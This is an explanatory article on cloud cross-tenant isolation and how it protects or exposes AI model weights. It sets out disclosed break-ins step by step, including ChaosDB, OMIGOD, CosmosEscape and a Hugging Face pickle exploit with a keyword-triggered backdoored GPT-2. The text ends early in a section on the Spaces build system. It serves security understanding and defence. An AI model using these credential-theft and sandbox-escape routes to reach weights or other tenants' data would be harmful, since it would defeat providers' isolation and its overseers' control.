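# Cross-Tenant Isolation Flaws in Cloud Providers and AI Hosting Platforms

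## How clouds keep customers apart, and where model weights sit

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a company that runs the data centres. To keep the price down, the provider puts many customers, or tenants, on the same machines. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, acknowledges that a customer may share a server with "an arbitrary and potentially malicious user". The large providers therefore promise that no tenant can reach another, and they build many systems to keep them apart.

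A cross-tenant flaw is a weakness on the provider side that lets one tenant read, change or control what belongs to another. The provider side is the hardware, software, keys and staff access that the provider runs and the customer can neither see nor configure. One example is ChaosDB, which the security company Wiz reported to Microsoft in August 2021. According to Wiz's *Case Study*, the flaw gave any Azure user full control over other customers' Cosmos DB databases. AI developers rent from the same providers, so a cross-tenant flaw could expose their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

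### What an account is

A new customer gets an account, which holds everything the customer creates in the cloud and has its own bill, users and rules about who may do what. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls accounts "the foundational security boundary" of its cloud. Azure's equivalent is the subscription, which Microsoft ties to a single directory of the customer's users. Google's is the project, which holds virtual machines and storage buckets (named stores for files), according to Google's *About resource hierarchy*. Projects can sit inside folders, and folders inside an organisation. Permissions pass down this hierarchy, so an employee with a powerful role at the top of the organisation also has it in every project below. A company's own projects are therefore much less isolated from one another than from a stranger's.

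The account boundary is the separation that the provider enforces between customers' accounts, subscriptions or projects. No physical barrier marks it, because customers usually share hardware. Google spreads its customers' data over tens of thousands of near-identical machines and reserves machines for one customer only in special cases, such as when the customer pays for a dedicated server. Microsoft's directory service may keep several customers' records on one disk, separated only by the directory software. Customers therefore rely on the provider's promise to keep them apart. Microsoft guarantees that "no customer can access or compromise co-tenants, either maliciously or accidentally".

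A provider's software has to keep customers separate on every request. On Google's cloud, a request first reaches a front-end server. A central identity service then determines who the caller is, and a permission system checks whether that caller is allowed to perform the requested action. The request reaches the storage or computing service only after passing these checks. If a service omits one of them, customers are no longer fully isolated from each other at that point, even if everything else works.

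### The layers that carry out the promise

| Layer | What it keeps apart | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and accelerator | The memory of programs and virtual machines on one chip | The chip's caches and data paths |
| Hypervisor | Virtual machines on one server | The hypervisor and the host system beside it |
| Container runtime | Packaged programs on one operating system | The operating system's kernel |
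| Kubernetes cluster | Groups of containers across many servers | The software that directs the cluster, and often the servers |
| Managed-service backend | Customers' data inside one product that the provider operates | The product's code, servers and internal keys |
| Identity system | Who may do what in which account | The directory and the keys that sign login tokens |
| Network fabric | One tenant's traffic from another's, and all tenants from the provider's own systems | Switches, cables and the filtering software |

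A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. A program called the hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart. Azure runs all customer code in virtual machines. On each server, the hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, and one special virtual machine holds the host operating system and a Microsoft agent. A customer's virtual machine never accesses the disk or network card directly, but sends requests to the host through shared memory. A separate system, the fabric controller, decides which server each virtual machine runs on and sends commands to the agents. Only the controller may open connections to the agents, and it treats their responses as untrusted, so that an attacker who compromises one server cannot easily move from there to the rest.

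The fabric controller is part of the control plane, the systems that create, configure and grant access to resources, as opposed to those that run customers' workloads. Azure's network also protects the controller by putting customers' servers, controllers and network devices on three separate segments and blocking any connection from the customers' segment to the other two. A new virtual machine cannot send or receive any traffic until the agent adds exceptions to its packet filter.

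Some tenants rent bare metal, a whole physical server without the provider's virtual machine layer. No other customer shares the server at the same time, and isolation from other customers depends more on the network fabric and the provider's control plane.

A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel with its neighbours. A single kernel bug can therefore be enough for an escape, which means getting from inside a container, virtual machine or query sandbox to the system that runs it. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, an official guide to sharing machines, rates containers as the weaker boundary for this reason, and Google rates its own containers the same way. Google accepts containers alone for programs that its staff have reviewed and that handle no untrusted data, but anything that runs outsiders' code must also go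 into a sandbox. AWS takes the firmest position. Its bulletin *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), on flaws in a common program for starting containers, says that AWS "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate customers. Some other companies that rent out computers do.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across many machines, and AI hosting platforms commonly build on it. A Kubernetes cluster consists of a control plane and worker machines called nodes. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs on a node is a pod, which is one container or a few that run together. A namespace is a named division of the cluster that lets an administrator give a team rights over only its own pods. A cluster administrator has rights in every namespace. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes the built-in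 role for this job, which permits any action on any resource in the cluster.

Kubernetes has no built-in notion of a tenant, and by default every pod can talk to every other pod over unencrypted connections. Anyone who wants to put several customers on one cluster has to separate them using namespaces, roles and network rules. AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, a guide for users of its managed Kubernetes service, calls the result a "semblance of multi-tenancy" and holds that only the cluster as a whole is a strong boundary. Its reason is that an attacker who escapes from a pod to its node can read every password, key and disk volume that any pod on that node uses. The attacker can also pose as the kubelet, the agent through which the control plane directs the node, and try to move on to other nodes.

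Giving each tenant separate nodes reduces what an attacker can steal at first, but all tenants still share the control plane. Giving each tenant a separate cluster ends that sharing too. AWS lists the drawbacks as the cost of a control plane for each customer, idle machines that other clusters can't use, and slower set-up. A platform with thousands of small customers therefore has strong commercial reasons to have them share clusters.

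### Managed services, identities and staff

A managed service is a database, notebook or AI service that the provider operates and customers use through an interface. Hypervisors and containers may surround it, but the service's own code decides whose data goes into each response, so it often needs broad access rights. In an example Google gives from its consumer products, Gmail is allowed to request any user's address book from the contacts service at any time. To limit this access, Google's identity system issues a short-lived ticket for the logged-in user, and the contacts service can then return only that user's data. When Google's cloud services call each other, they usually use a standing identity that acts for a whole service rather than such tickets.

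The severity of an isolation failure depends on what the broken part can access. Its blast radius is the number of tenants and the data it exposes. The worst arrangement is a service that relies on a platform-wide key, a single secret that opens every tenant's resources. A forgotten password on a shared backend may expose every tenant, a larger blast radius than that of a clever escape onto a server with only one.

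The provider side also includes its employees. Google's June 2026 account of their access is more detailed than Microsoft's. Most Google staff cannot open a command line on production machines. They work through intermediary programs that accept a fixed set of commands, and risky commands need a colleague's approval. Special rights usually expire within a day. A few teams working on low-level systems keep command-line access, with approval. One emergency route needs no approval, in case Google locks itself out, and its keys are stored offline in tamper-resistant hardware. Google applies the strictest controls to most of its production services and keeps a register of exceptions. Microsoft's engineers have no default access to customer data but receive it under supervision when a task requires it. Subcontractors may also receive access. Outside auditors check samples of that access, but tenants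 cannot check it themselves and have to trust both companies' accounts.

### Three kinds of failure

A laboratory that keeps its model weights in a rented storage bucket can lose them through its own misconfiguration. For example, an engineer might open the bucket to anyone with the link to send a checkpoint to a contractor, then forget to close it. In that case the provider's software works as the customer configured it, and the laboratory could have found the mistake by reviewing its own settings.

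A provider-side flaw can expose the laboratory's model weights even if the laboratory has configured everything correctly. For example, a provider might offer a tool that converts model files from one format to another. If the tool checks that the caller has an account but not that the file belongs to that account, another tenant could request a conversion of the laboratory's checkpoint and download the result. The laboratory's logs may look normal because the provider's own tool read the file.

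An intruder who steals a provider's credentials may not need a software flaw. The intruder tricks one of the provider's support technicians into giving up a login, opens the support console and copies the laboratory's disk. The console gives the intruder the same access as any technician. The laboratory can do little to prevent this except ensure that technicians' access is not enough to read the weights.

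Whether a fault is a misconfiguration or a provider-side flaw can depend on who owns the system. If a laboratory lets all pods connect to each other on its own Kubernetes cluster, that is a misconfiguration. The same fault is a provider-side flaw when a hosting platform introduces it on a cluster shared by its customers, who have no setting to correct it.

### Why AI hosting is a special case

A company that sells payroll software lets its customers enter data, so an attacker must find a bug before they can run a program on its servers. An AI hosting platform, which stores, trains or runs customers' models on its own or rented machines, lets tenants run their own training scripts, notebooks and containers. So does a GPU cloud, a provider that mainly rents out accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI. The industry calls newer GPU clouds neoclouds. An attacker can therefore run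 code on either kind of service by subscribing to it. Google treats running customers' arbitrary code as one of its riskier workloads and puts more layers of isolation around it.

Even a tenant who uploads only a model may be uploading a program. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects in memory to a file and loading them back. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions for a small interpreter. Most of the instructions rebuild plain data, but some fetch a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate files need these instructions to reconstruct complicated parts of a model, but a malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands. The code runs while the file loads, before anyone queries the model. Python's manual page for the format, *pickle*, warns that it "is not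 secure" and tells programmers to load only data they trust.

Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats because they confine a file to data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to follow, but they have not displaced pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Each was created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The team found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. That share covers only new repositories. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked model downloads across the site and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising, partly because publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it.

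Filtering is of limited help. Hugging Face scans uploads with PickleScan, but in tests by Qin and colleagues it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Loaders that allow only approved functions also reject many legitimate models. A platform that wants to accept the models its customers already have must treat each one as a program.

Pickle is most dangerous to a provider in services that nobody built for running customers' code. A tenant who rents a virtual machine can already run anything inside it and gains nothing from a booby-trapped file there. A service that previews, converts or serves uploaded models on the provider's own machines is different, because there the file's instructions run next to the provider's credentials. (A poisoned public model that attacks whoever downloads it is a separate problem. It strikes inside the victim's own account, and no boundary between tenants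 has to break.)

### The path of one set of weights

A full copy of a model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. When a developer trains such a model on rented machines, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights so far, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. The checkpoint goes to disks in the nodes or to a file system that all the nodes share. The hypervisor, the provider's agent on each node, and the servers behind the shared file system can reach it there. If the provider manages the Kubernetes cluster, its control plane and every cluster administrator can too. Bare metal has no hypervisor, but the provider still has the system that installs and wipes servers, and a small management computer inside each server for controlling it remotely.

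Finished checkpoints move to a storage bucket, where the storage service can read them and the identity system decides who gets access. By default, Google encrypts stored data with keys it owns and manages, which protects against tampered disk firmware or a stolen drive. The storage service still has to decrypt the files for anyone the identity system approves. On Azure, a single secret key gives access to all the data in a storage account, although the customer can issue signed links that expire and give access to less. Backup systems hold more copies. For covered services, Microsoft commits to erasing the copies that remain after a customer deletes data, within 90 days after the retention period ends.

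To run the model, a server reads the weights from the bucket and loads them into the memory of its accelerators. The weights are normally unencrypted there because the chip has to calculate with them. The software closest to them is the hypervisor, the host operating system and the accelerator's driver. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that encrypts memory in use and proves to the customer which software is running, aims to prevent some of this software from reading the weights. A large model also spreads over many accelerators, which constantly exchange data over the network fabric. According to its June 2024 description, Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its infrastructure, except for some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within a data centre's physical defences. Google does not name AI training as one of them, though it fits the description.

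The last stop for the weights is the serving endpoint, the address where users send their requests. If the developer runs the endpoint on the same rented machines, the systems that could already reach the weights still can, and so can the provider's gateway that receives the requests. The developer can instead hand the model to a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers AWS customers models from many makers. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one deployment account per model maker. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the model makers can't access them. The weights are then outside the developer's account, and AWS controls every setting and log that protects them.

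## Researchers' break-ins to managed cloud services

Some of the most detailed evidence about the boundaries between cloud accounts comes from researchers who sign up for a live service like any other tenant and try to break out of the space the provider has given them. By custom, they stop once it is clear that they could reach other tenants, touch only their own test data, and report the flaw privately so that the provider can fix it before anyone publishes the details. Providers pay for such reports; Microsoft has included cloud services in its reward programme since 2014, and in 2021 it raised the rewards for cross-tenant flaws.

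A successful break-in proves that the route existed in production and led to the provider's real keys. Determining whether a criminal used the route first requires the provider's logs. Wiz, which discovered the three flaws described below (ChaosDB, OMIGOD and CosmosEscape), has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells cloud security products and is now owned by Alphabet, the parent of Google, whose cloud competes with Azure. However, Microsoft has acknowledged and fixed all three flaws, so the steps of the attacks are not in serious doubt.

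All three concern Azure, but this is weak evidence of how Azure compares with its rivals, because researchers find flaws where they look. Microsoft argues that, as a leading cloud provider and a large seller of security products, it is "of greater interest to researchers and security competitors alike".

### ChaosDB: from a notebook to other customers' keys

Cosmos DB is Azure's flagship managed database. Every Cosmos DB account has a primary key, a secret that lets its holder read, change and delete everything in the account's databases. In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter notebooks to the service. A notebook is a web page where the user writes and runs code and sees the result as a table or chart. Microsoft ran this code in a container on its own servers and placed the account's database credentials in the container so that the notebook could fetch data.

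Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes how two of the company's researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik, opened a notebook in their own account in August 2021 and used it to gain access to other customers' databases.

Notebooks are meant to run users' code, so running code in one was not a breach. Microsoft evidently intended that code to run as an unprivileged user, and Python code did. But each programming language had its own helper process, and the one for C# ran as root, Linux's administrator account, so C# code did too. The researchers used this to gain root access throughout the container, but they were still confined to it.

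The next barrier was a set of firewall rules that blocked connections from the container to three destinations on Microsoft's internal network. Microsoft had set these rules inside the container, where root can change anything, so the researchers used their root access to delete them. Wiz recommended enforcing the rules outside the container, where a tenant could not change them even as root.

With the rules gone, the researchers queried the addresses that the rules had blocked. One belonged to the metadata service, which gives an Azure virtual machine information about itself. The researchers' notebook ran on Linux, but the service returned details of a Windows machine in a subscription they did not own. That machine was the host running their container. Another address belonged to WireServer, an Azure service that sends each virtual machine the settings for its add-on software, along with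 the keys for decrypting any secrets in those settings.

WireServer treated the request as if it came from the host's own management agent. It required the caller to supply a certificate, a digital identity document with a matching private key, and used it to encrypt the reply. But it never checked whether the certificate belonged to the agent, so the researchers supplied one they had made themselves. They expected to get back a single pair of keys but received 25 Microsoft certificates, each with its private key.

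One of these certificates let them log in to Service Fabric, Microsoft's counterpart to Kubernetes, which ran the Cosmos DB containers. There they could list more than 500 Cosmos DB instances in the regional cluster, including other customers'. Each entry contained the account's encrypted primary key, which they could decrypt with another of the 25 certificates. The same method gave them the access tokens for other customers' notebooks, which would have let an attacker run code in those notebooks, and the passwords to the storage that held saved notebooks.

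By then the researchers no longer needed the notebook. They had learned from log files that there were Service Fabric management panels on the public internet. They scanned for these panels, found more than 100 across several regions, and needed only a single certificate to log in. An attacker who had copied that certificate could have kept administering the service from anywhere after losing access to the original container. The researchers used 6 of the 25 secrets and stopped there because this much power was "beyond what we felt comfortable exploring", according to Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021).

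Ohfeld and Tzadik had already gone somewhat beyond their own test data by listing other tenants' instances and checking whether any belonged to Wiz's customers. Microsoft investigated and concluded that neither researcher, nor anyone else, had read customer data through the flaw.

### Who was exposed to ChaosDB, and what Microsoft did

Many of the exposed customers had never used the notebook feature. Wiz's *ChaosDB* explains that from February 2021, Microsoft turned it on for every new Cosmos DB account and turned it off again if the customer had not used it within three days. *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021), from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, also describes the feature as enabled by default. The three-day limit gave incomplete protection because primary keys are long-lived, so an attacker who copied one on the second day could still have used it months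 later.

Wiz reported the flaw to Microsoft on 12 August 2021. Within 48 hours Microsoft had disabled notebooks for all customers, and by 16 August it had revoked some of the exposed credentials. It paid the researchers $40,000 and confirmed that the flaw affected several thousand customers. Because attackers might already have copied customers' primary keys, Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to generate new ones.

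Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about whether that was enough. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* says the company notified customers who were actively using notebooks or had created an account between 7 and 13 August, the period of the research. Microsoft also searched its logs for past similar activity and found no unauthorised access other than the researchers'. Wiz countered that the flaw had been open for at least several months, and possibly years, and urged every Cosmos DB customer to take precautions. Both positions may be reasonable. Microsoft's search result is good news, but outsiders can't judge how much the logs would have recorded, and changing a key is a minor inconvenience compared with losing a database.

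Microsoft and Wiz also differed on whether customers could have protected themselves. Microsoft recommended firewall rules and private network links, so that a database accepts connections only from places its owner has approved. Wiz thought no configuration choice had made customers vulnerable or could have protected them. Network restrictions would probably have stopped the simplest attack, in which a thief uses a copied key over the open internet, but they are a much less convincing defence against someone with administrator rights over the systems that run the database.

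### OMIGOD: a flaw in software that Azure installed

Less than three weeks after ChaosDB became public, Wiz announced four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an open-source agent sponsored by Microsoft that collects statistics from Linux machines and keeps their settings consistent. Azure installed OMI in a customer's virtual machine when the customer turned on certain services, such as log collection, and it ran as root. Customers rarely knew it was there, because Azure's documentation hardly mentioned it and the Azure portal did not show which machines had it.

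The worst of the four flaws, which Wiz's *OMIGOD* analyses in detail, let an outsider run commands on a machine without logging in. OMI could accept commands over the network, and each request was supposed to include a user name and password. OMI rejected requests with a wrong password, but if a request had no login details, OMI carried it out as root.

Two ordinary programming mistakes together caused this. For each request, OMI stored a user number, which was zero until a successful login replaced it. On Linux, user zero is root. OMI checked the login only when the request contained login details, so a request without them skipped the check and kept the zero. A minimal fix was to start with an invalid number instead.

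The other three flaws let someone who already had limited access to a machine become root on it. They affected more customers, because most Azure services that installed OMI did not open it to the network. According to Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021), the remote flaw affected only customers who used one of a few management products that allowed remote access. Wiz estimated that OMIGOD put thousands of Azure customers and millions of machines at risk, and found that over 65% of a small sample of Azure tenants were exposed. Because those figures cover all four flaws, the number of machines open to a stranger on the internet would have been much smaller.

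OMIGOD did not breach the isolation between tenants, although it is often mentioned together with ChaosDB. An attacker who exploited it over the network gained control of a single machine running OMI. The hypervisor still isolated that machine from its neighbours, and the attacker could not reach any platform-wide key, but could then try to move through the same victim's account. A customer could also have blocked the remote attack with a firewall around the virtual machine, which Microsoft recommended as an extra defence. As with provider-side flaws, the customer had not chosen the vulnerable software and, in most cases, did not know it was there.

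That made it unclear who should repair OMI. Customers normally maintain the software inside the virtual machines they rent, and Microsoft at first applied this rule to OMI. *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021), a notice by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quotes Microsoft's instruction that customers "must update vulnerable extensions". According to the running log in Wiz's *“Secret” Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021), Microsoft's instructions did not work on the afternoon of the announcement, 14 September, because Azure's Linux machines were not set up to download from the place where the new version was stored. Microsoft corrected the instructions within hours, but Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines the next day.

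On 17 September, Microsoft announced automatic updates for OMI agents that Azure services had installed, and by early October it had completed most of them. Customers remained responsible for updating copies they had installed themselves, on-premises machines, and cloud machines that the automatic update had missed.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before this was finished. By 17 September, Wiz knew of widespread attempts by criminals who mine cryptocurrency and by Mirai, a network of hijacked machines used to flood websites with traffic. SecurityWeek's *Mirai Botnet Starts Exploiting OMIGOD Flaw* adds that Mirai closed the OMI port after getting in, to keep other attackers out. Attackers may have known about the flaw earlier, because Microsoft had put the corrected code in OMI's public repository on 12 August, almost four weeks before it released the official update. Anyone who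 compared the old and new code could have worked out what the flaw was.

### CosmosEscape: one key for every database

In November 2025 Wiz broke into Cosmos DB again, this time without a notebook and with some help from an AI system. Customers can query Cosmos DB in several languages, including SQL and Gremlin. Gremlin is for graphs, which store things and the links between them, such as people and their friendships. Avrahami and Maman (2026) report in *CosmosEscape* that they first noticed an odd error message. It came from .NET, Microsoft's software framework, but most open-source Gremlin engines run on Java, so Microsoft had apparently written its own.

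An SQL database usually matches a query to a fixed set of operations, but Gremlin engines often turn the query into program code and run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code from doing anything except answer the query. Cosmos DB did this with .NET code, but its restrictions did not adequately account for reflection, a feature that lets a running .NET program look up other pieces of code and call them. By running queries on their own database, the researchers got past the restrictions to read and write files and finally to run any program on the server.

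The server they had reached was part of the DB Gateway, a service that runs queries for many tenants on shared clusters. The databases were elsewhere, so escaping the query sandbox did not directly expose anyone's data. But the gateway had to connect to all those databases to run the queries, and the researchers looked for how it did so.

The gateway accessed a customer's account as the customer's own applications did, by presenting the account's primary key. It fetched each primary key from another system when needed instead of storing them all. To prove that these requests were genuine, it used a secret called a signing key. Credentials on the gateway's cluster gave access to the signing key, so the researchers, who now controlled a gateway server, could obtain it too.

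The signing key, which Avrahami and Maman named the Cosmos Master Key, worked for every account, in every region and for every query language, so customers who had never used Gremlin were as exposed as those who had. The systems that accepted the key were reachable from the public internet. A safer key would have worked only for the account whose query the gateway was handling at the time.

An attacker with such a key could use the Config Store to find databases worth opening. Each region had its own Config Store, a directory that listed every Cosmos DB account's name, network settings, and owner's subscription and organisation numbers. The directory was itself a Cosmos DB database, so the master key could retrieve its primary key too. An attacker could then search the directory for a particular organisation's accounts and fetch the primary key for each.

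### Why private databases were exposed too

With CosmosEscape, network restrictions on a Cosmos DB database did not contain the damage from a stolen primary key. Customers can block public internet access to a database and allow connections only from chosen addresses or a private network. Microsoft had recommended this after ChaosDB, and many security teams would expect it to limit what someone could do with a stolen key.

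An attacker who controlled the gateway could connect to private databases directly because the gateway itself enforced the network restriction. It looked up an account's network settings in the Config Store and decided whether to let a connection through. Avrahami and Maman add that the master key gave write access to the Config Store, so an attacker might also have been able to change a customer's network settings, but they do not report having done this.

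Network isolation and key protection both depended on one server that also ran code derived from tenants' queries, so a single escape defeated both. On the customer's settings page, they look like two separate defences.

The exposure included Microsoft's own data. Entra ID, the directory service that handles logins for Azure customers, keeps some of its data in Cosmos DB, as do Teams and the Copilot assistant. Avrahami and Maman conclude that these databases were potentially accessible and that the flaw could have led to attacks on the services that use them. They did not attempt such an attack, so it is unknown how far one would have got. Reading a service's database may not be enough to take over the service, depending on what data it holds and how the service protects that data.

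### Microsoft's response to CosmosEscape

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft acknowledged it the same day. Two days later, Microsoft blocked the vulnerable entry point for Gremlin queries. Removing the master key took until July 2026, when Microsoft finished introducing a new credential system in all regions. Wiz published its findings on 30 July. Customers did not need to install or change anything.

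InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* collects reactions from engineers, some of whom thought the full repair had taken too long. Others replied that the gateway needed the master key to fetch the primary key for each request. Removing the master key meant rebuilding how the service obtained its credentials while customers and Microsoft itself were still using the service. That seems a fair defence of the engineers who did the work in 2026, but less so of the original design, which relied so heavily on one secret that nobody could remove it quickly. The quick fix closed the only known route to the key, but until the new credentials were in place, another flaw that let a tenant run code on the gateway could have exposed the key again.

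Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Microsoft as saying it had "fully addressed" the problem and found "no evidence of customer impact based on our investigations". Microsoft did not say how many customers the flaw could have affected. Outside experts told Reuters the flaw was serious. Karl Fosaaen of the security company NetSPI said sensitive data often ends up in Cosmos DB, but also that researchers make such discoveries in cloud services from time to time.

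The assurance about customer impact is hard to evaluate because, as InfoQ points out, neither company has said when the vulnerable query engine and the signing key went into service, or what period Microsoft's log review covered. "No evidence" means much less if the flaw existed for years and the review covered only the most recent months. Microsoft published its own advisory on ChaosDB but not on CosmosEscape, which also has no entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

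### What Microsoft had repaired after ChaosDB, and what came back

In 2021, between the two break-ins, Microsoft switched off notebooks, the part of Cosmos DB where ChaosDB began, pending a security redesign. It also revoked credentials and said it was exploring changes to its threat model and extra monitoring to detect unintended access to data.

Notebooks later returned, and in 2022 another security company, Orca Security, found that some requests to them no longer needed a login. Microsoft (2022) traced this flaw, which Orca named CosMiss, to a change in a backend interface that August. An attacker first had to know a random 128-bit identifier for the victim's notebook session, which expired within an hour. Orca could run code in the notebook's container by changing files there, while Microsoft stressed that the flaw gave no ability to execute notebooks and no access to data in the Cosmos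 DB account. Although a login check had failed again, the outcome was more encouraging than that of ChaosDB because Orca did not get from the notebook to a store of other customers' keys.

CosmosEscape began in the query engine, so none of the repairs to notebooks would have stopped it. As in ChaosDB, a server running tenants' code could obtain credentials for other tenants' databases. In 2021 those credentials were certificates that WireServer sent to the notebook's host, and in 2025 they led to a signing key that the gateway used. CosmosEscape was worse in one respect, because its master key could fetch the primary key of any account on the service. The ChaosDB researchers had decrypted primary keys from one regional cluster's list, though their certificate also worked in other regions.

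Nobody has published the age of the signing key, so "came back" may be the wrong description. The key could have been in use in 2021 and left unchanged by the repairs to notebooks, which would mean that the response to ChaosDB was too narrow. Microsoft could also have added it later, when it had every reason to know the danger, which would mean that the lesson of ChaosDB did not reach the people who designed the gateway. These two failures call for different remedies.

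In a post about its plans for multitenancy, published between the two discoveries, Microsoft described "credential isolation", which means giving a component credentials for only one tenant "whenever possible". This makes it harder for an attacker who finds a vulnerability to get keys to other tenants' data. The master key violated this principle. "Whenever possible" allows exceptions, and an engineer would be tempted to make one for a gateway that has to open every customer's database.

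### Tenants' code next to the provider's keys

Wiz's framework for describing such failures, PEACH, starts with the interface that customers use. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* treats complex interfaces as more likely to be vulnerable, so a form that accepts a name and address is a smaller risk than a database client. A reviewer then asks whether tenants share the interface or each have their own copy, and what kind of boundary separates them.

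PEACH stands for privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene, which determine how strong a boundary between tenants is in practice. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* argues that a boundary is only as strong as the weakest link in its design or implementation. ChaosDB shows that the type of boundary alone is a poor guide to its strength. As Wiz understood the system, each tenant's notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine, a seemingly strong form of isolation. The researchers did not have to break out of the virtual machine, because Microsoft's own services delivered the keys into it.

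The table lists the gaps Wiz identified in ChaosDB and applies the same five questions to Avrahami and Maman's account of CosmosEscape.

| Quality | What PEACH requires | ChaosDB (2021) | CosmosEscape (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | No tenant can read or change another's data without permission | The tenant's virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate | The gateway could fetch the primary key of any account |
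| Encryption | A separate key protects each tenant's data | One shared key protected the primary keys of many tenants | Encryption played no part in the published chain |
| Authentication | Each tenant has its own credential for dealing with the control plane, and the provider checks it | WireServer accepted a certificate that the researchers had made | One signing key was valid for all tenants |
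| Connectivity | Machines can reach only the systems they need | The firewall rules were inside the container, and Service Fabric was reachable from it | Public endpoints accepted the signing key |
| Hygiene | The interface and its host hold no secrets that open other tenants' systems | The host could obtain 25 certificates, most of them unrelated to the tenant | Credentials on the gateway's cluster led to the master key |

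Hygiene is the most important row here. Software that runs tenants' code will sometimes let that code escape, and a careful provider has to plan for that. If the researchers had escaped from the Gremlin sandbox onto a server that held only their own primary key, they would have gained nothing beyond the access they already had to their own database. The flaw would have embarrassed Microsoft and probably earned Wiz a small payment. Because the researchers could also reach other credentials, the flaw threatened every customer of the service.

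A provider can avoid this arrangement in two obvious ways. It can give each tenant a separate copy of the component that runs its code, with only that tenant's credentials inside. Wiz regards a well-hardened virtual machine as a suitable boundary between tenants even when the interface is complex. Separate copies cost more because many of them will sit idle. Alternatively, the provider can keep a shared component but issue it a short-lived credential for each request, as Google does with the tickets that limit Gmail to one user's contacts. An attacker inside the component could then misuse the credentials of tenants whose requests were passing through, but could not pick a victim from a directory.

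PEACH fits ChaosDB well, but that is weak evidence for the framework because Wiz used ChaosDB as one of its worked examples. CosmosEscape is a better test because it came later. Someone who knew the gateway's internals would have identified the signing key as a problem by asking the hygiene question. A customer could not have, because the key did not appear in any setting or log available to customers, and providers' assurances about isolation do not usually list internal credentials.

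Cosmos DB stores application records, and nobody has shown that either flaw exposed a model's weights. The risk to model developers comes from a service holding a credential that spans tenants, whatever kind of data that credential unlocks. A service that converts or serves uploaded models can hold one too, and researchers have since found this on AI hosting platforms. InfoQ suggests asking the operator of any such service where it holds a credential that spans tenants and what it would take to remove it.

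## Researchers' break-ins to AI hosting platforms

In 2024, Wiz published accounts of breaking into the AI hosting platforms Hugging Face (April), Replicate (May) and SAP AI Core (July). The team included Ohfeld and Tzadik, who had found ChaosDB three years earlier. All three companies have fixed the flaws, so the findings describe the platforms as they were in early 2024.

Many AI hosting platforms are tenants of a larger cloud. Hugging Face's service ran on AWS and Replicate's on Google's cloud. AWS treats Hugging Face as a single customer, so the account boundary it enforces surrounds the whole company. Inside that boundary, only Hugging Face's own measures keep its customers apart. All three break-ins succeeded without breaching the underlying cloud's boundary.

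### Hugging Face: a model that ran code

Hugging Face lets visitors try models on its website through its Inference API, which runs the models on Hugging Face's machines. Any user could upload a model for the service to run, including one saved as a pickle file. Hugging Face put a warning label on pickle files that looked dangerous, but it ran them anyway.

Wiz researchers copied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and changed it so that loading it also ran their own code. They uploaded it as a private model and sent it a prompt, and the code ran. A later version answered ordinary questions normally but carried out commands when a prompt contained a preset keyword.

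The code was running in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster managed by AWS. From there the researchers could reach the metadata service, the kind of service the ChaosDB team had used to learn about the machine hosting their notebook. On AWS, this service also issues credentials for the machine. The researchers obtained their node's credentials and exchanged them for a Kubernetes token with the node's rights. The exchange required the cluster's name. They failed to guess it, but the node's credentials also let them list the servers in the account, and a label on the servers contained the name.

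The researchers had taken on the node's identity without leaving their container. Wiz's summary mentions "container escape techniques", but the steps it describes are network requests. The new token let the researchers list every pod in the cluster and read secrets that would have helped an attacker move further through it.

It is less certain how much customer data the researchers could have reached. Wiz wrote that it could gain access to other customers' models, and a short entry in its catalogue of cloud incidents also lists their apps and datasets. The steps in the detailed account end with reaching the secrets, however, and do not include opening another customer's model. The researchers may have stopped there out of caution, and secrets in a shared cluster often do give access to other tenants' data.

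Wiz recommended using a newer version of the metadata service and limiting how far its replies can travel, so that they reach the node but not its pods. The weakness was a common default in AWS's managed Kubernetes, and Wiz had built a public training exercise around it before studying Hugging Face, so an attacker would not have needed unusual skill to find it. AWS would see the weakness as a misconfiguration by its customer, Hugging Face, but it was a provider-side flaw for Hugging Face's own customers.

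### Hugging Face: the build system for apps

Hugging Face also hosts customers' AI applications in a service called Spaces. The customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building an image, which is the stored file from which a container starts. Hugging Face builds the image and then runs the app.

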